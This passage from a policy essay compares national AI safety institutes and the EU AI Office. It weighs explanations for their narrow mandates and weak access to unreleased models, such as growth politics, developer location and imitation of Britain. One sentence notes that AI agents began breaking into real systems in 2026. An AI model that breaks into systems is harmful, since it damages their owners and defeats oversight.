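The older strategies explain the institutes' choice of subjects in some countries but not others. Canada fits this explanation fairly well, since CIFAR mostly funded work its scientists already knew. Japan fits too, because its institute spent two years helping companies use AI, although ministries had been writing such guidance long before. France doesn't fit, because the economy ministry ran the strategy but INESIA put security subjects first. In Britain, ministers removed the work on bias, which had the clearest roots in the strategy years.

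South Korea's record points the other way, because Yoon's plan for a higher national rank in AI listed safety among its tasks.

If the older programmes had an effect, it was most likely in Canada and Singapore, the two countries where their money or staff passed directly into the new institute. Their influence there on who did the research is clearer than any limit they placed on what the institute could study.

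### No leading developer at home

The institutes may be weak because the strongest developers are in another country. If so, the governments that host those developers would have powers that institutes elsewhere lack, and those institutes would struggle to get access to unreleased models.

Where AI developers are based does not determine which governments have power over them. The United States hosts OpenAI and Anthropic, but its center cannot compel either. The EU hosts no leading developer but has power over all of them because they want to sell in its market. Canada, Japan and South Korea have smaller markets that a developer could more easily stay out of, so the location of developers may still make these governments cautious about legislating.

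The second half fits much better. Canada, Japan and South Korea all have agreements with developers, but none is known to guarantee early access. Singapore is a hard test because its sovereign wealth fund is one of Anthropic's main investors and its residents use Anthropic's Claude at nearly six times the rate expected from its population. Even so, Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's regional head of policy, said that Singapore gets no priority access to unreleased models (Koh 2026, *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*).

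Britain is the exception among the five, but its 17 days without early access to American models in autumn 2026 showed how much that depended on the US government. Smaller domestic companies are only a partial substitute, as South Korea's conflict of interest over state-funded models shows.

### Copying Britain

The British institute came first, so later governments may have copied it. If so, their institutes should have the same tasks as Britain's and should have followed its later changes.

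The order of events looks right. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) credits the Bletchley summit with institutes in seven places, and OMFIF's June 2024 comparison, *National approaches to AI safety diverge in focus*, describes Japan's as "very similar to the UK's". The institutes turned out to be alike mostly in their name, official aims and lack of powers. Japan's was to do no research, Canada's mainly funds professors, and France's employs nobody. South Korean officials visited the American and Japanese institutes as well as the British one before settling on a plan.

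Other countries did not all follow Britain's later changes either. When ministers dropped "safety" from the British institute's name in February 2025, Japan and South Korea kept the word in the names of their institutes. France had opened INESIA two weeks earlier, with "security" already in its name and a remit that still covered ordinary AI systems.

Kenya was a founding member of the international network, but in August 2025 Africa still had no dedicated centre for AI safety research and policy, according to *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*. A government can adopt the idea at a summit and still lack the money to carry it out. Copying between governments probably explains why the institutes appeared when they did, and perhaps why none of the five began as a regulator, but it explains little about why their work differs so much.

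### Keeping out of regulation to keep access

British ministers have long argued that developers cooperate with the institute because it doesn't regulate them. If so, institutes without regulatory powers should get good access, and a body with those powers should lose it.

Britain's institute got good access. But as far as anyone knows, the Canadian, Japanese, South Korean and Singaporean institutes are just as powerless and have had much less access. Companies seem to want testers who are competent as well as harmless, and a government can't make its testers competent by promising not to legislate.

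The EU is the better test, but it is too early for a clear result. Developers have not left the European market. Yicai reported that more than 180 organisations, including OpenAI, signed the EU's code on labelling AI-generated content, although labelling is far less of a burden for a company than showing an unreleased model to a regulator. By early December 2026 the AI Office had held its powers for only four months, and a reply to a formal request is not evidence of goodwill.

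Voluntary access also lets the developer decide how much testers see. Variengien and Martinet noted in *AI Safety Institutes* that a thorough evaluation may require more than an ordinary interface. Testers learn more if they can also study the model before its final training or examine its internal workings. Robert Trager, an AI governance specialist cited by OMFIF, compared voluntary commitments to letting car manufacturers regulate themselves.

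Ministers may have avoided regulatory powers because they believed developers would leave, even if that belief was wrong. The belief is well documented in Britain, and Kim Myuhng-joo came close to expressing it in South Korea when he promised to cooperate with companies instead of regulating them. It wasn't universal, since Canada's government had proposed audits and stop orders for AI systems two years before it opened its institute.

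### The turn to growth in 2025

The last rival explanation is political. After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and delegates at the Paris summit discussed investment, governments may have trimmed their safety plans to please Washington or their own voters. If so, the limits should date from 2025 and appear in all five countries at about the same time.

Britain fits the political explanation best. Heijmans, Högklint and Ferreira Gomes (2026), in *Inspiration for AI Diplomacy*, a study for the Dutch foreign ministry, interpret the timing of the British institute's renaming as an attempt to avoid offending the Americans over free expression. They also note that the British government has put several AI bills on hold. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* likewise attributes the institute's change of scope to politics rather than a technical finding. If American pressure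 was the cause, British ministers responded early, renaming their institute almost four months before Lutnick renamed the American one.

But Britain was already reluctant to regulate under the previous government. In 2024, Ellie Sweet, a senior official for AI regulation, told an OMFIF seminar that it was better to let existing regulators apply the principles than to build "a whole new regulatory framework".

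In several other countries, the dates don't fit well with Trump's return to office as the explanation. Canada's AI bill lapsed because of a political crisis two weeks before he took office, though the decision not to revive it came later. Japan had preferred soft law since 2017, and late in 2025 its government greatly increased funding for its AI safety institute. South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the president elected the following June changed little. The French government had renamed its AI summit before Trump returned to office.

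There is even less evidence that pressure from voters explains the limits. In Canada half the public sees AI as a threat to humanity, and Japan's government presented its first basic plan partly as an answer to public concern. Governments may have turned towards growth because voters worried about jobs and prices, but that wouldn't explain limiting a safety institute.

### Does the adoption argument protect safety budgets?

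Several of these explanations depend on the assumption that growth and safety compete. Ministers who use the adoption argument deny this. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, has made one of the fullest cases for their view. In September 2026 she compared AI with civil aviation, where passengers expect to arrive safely because of "hundreds, if not thousands of standards and regulations". She said that aviation would never have grown without such assurances, and that AI will need similar arrangements (AsiaOne, *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation*, 2026).

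This argument is very useful to anyone defending a budget, because a finance minister can accept it without believing in a catastrophe, and it makes safety spending part of the growth plan instead of a charge against it. The governments of Britain, Canada and Japan, which talked constantly about adoption, all gave their institutes more money in 2025 or 2026. A committee of the British House of Commons also used the argument to ask for legal powers, and Teo's comparison supports such powers too, since aviation authorities can ground an aircraft.

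Developers like it as well. Koh reported that Dale Finlay, who runs Anthropic's business in Southeast Asia, called trust "the most essential element of AI adoption" when the company opened its Singapore office. Finlay was there to sell Claude, so the claim is weak evidence, though it may still be true.

The argument that safety spending helps growth can fail, because a minister who thinks safety slows growth has a reason to cut it. Lutnick wanted growth as much as Teo does, but he thought safety rules had held it back. In 2025 he promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. Carvao (2025) found the statement somewhat contradictory, because Lutnick also wanted the center to uphold national security standards.

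The American budget, however, didn't fall. The center receives US$10 million a year, according to ABC News, the same figure OMFIF gave for the institute in 2024. That is about an eighth of the British budget, which implies that the British institute gets roughly US$80 million a year. The center's public reports and stable leadership disappeared anyway, so a protected budget does not guarantee useful work.

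Critics have mostly attacked what people do in the name of safety, not the link between trust and use. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), by Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of AI Now, argues that AI developers and some safety organisations have replaced established safety methods with vaguer ones, which make it easier to adopt military AI quickly and at higher risk. On this view, a growth-minded government may fund safety work generously and get approval for products that stricter safety standards, such as those of nuclear engineering, would reject.

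Teo's comparison has another weakness. Passengers hear about plane crashes, but people who buy office software don't find out whether the model behind it could help someone make a pathogen. People lose trust over failures they can see, such as leaked data or wrong answers, so an institute that has to justify itself by the trust it builds will find tests for these failures easier to defend than tests for rare and severe ones. This difference has shrunk somewhat since AI agents began breaking into real systems in 2026, because severe risks are now in the news.

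The argument probably helps to keep institutes open and funded, but it does little to protect their independence or their work on particular subjects. British ministers used it in the same announcement in which they removed bias from the institute's remit. Even its effect on funding is uncertain, because most of the increases came during a run of alarming incidents.

### How much eight cases can settle

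Recent scholarship gives more support to the general idea that older institutions shape AI governance than to the specific claim that older strategies explain the institutes' limits. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that older institutions lead to different AI governance in the United States, the EU and China because they affect incentives, the capacity to enforce rules and what the public accepts as legitimate. This fits the contrast between the American center and the AI Office, but it is too general to explain why Canada funds professors while Japan writes manuals.

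*Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on AI sovereignty, concludes that strategies direct institutions towards some priorities and make some risks more visible than others. It also warns that policy texts are a better guide to what governments intended than to what they later did. If so, a strategy that left out severe risks may have made officials slower to notice them, but its text alone could not prove that.

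Comparing more governments helps only up to a point. With eight governments and at least five possible causes, far too many combinations of causes have no example. Only the EU has strong powers over developers, and it differs from the rest in many other ways, above all in having a market that developers can't easily give up. The cases are also not independent, because the same officials met at the same summits and visited one another's institutes.

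The sociologist Stanley Lieberson argued in "Small N's and Big Conclusions" (1991) that comparing a few cases identifies a cause only if that cause always has its effect and no other cause interferes. These conditions rarely hold for governments. The EU refutes the claim that growth strategies always produce weak institutes, but one counterexample cannot refute the weaker claim that such strategies made narrow mandates more likely.

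Internal government documents would be more useful than adding another ten countries to the comparison. If an early draft of an institute's mandate included testing frontier models, and officials removed that task because the chosen host could not do it, that would be direct evidence that the choice of host narrowed the institute's work. If the task was missing before anyone had picked a host, the host could not explain the omission, and researchers would need to look instead at the ministers who wrote the first draft.
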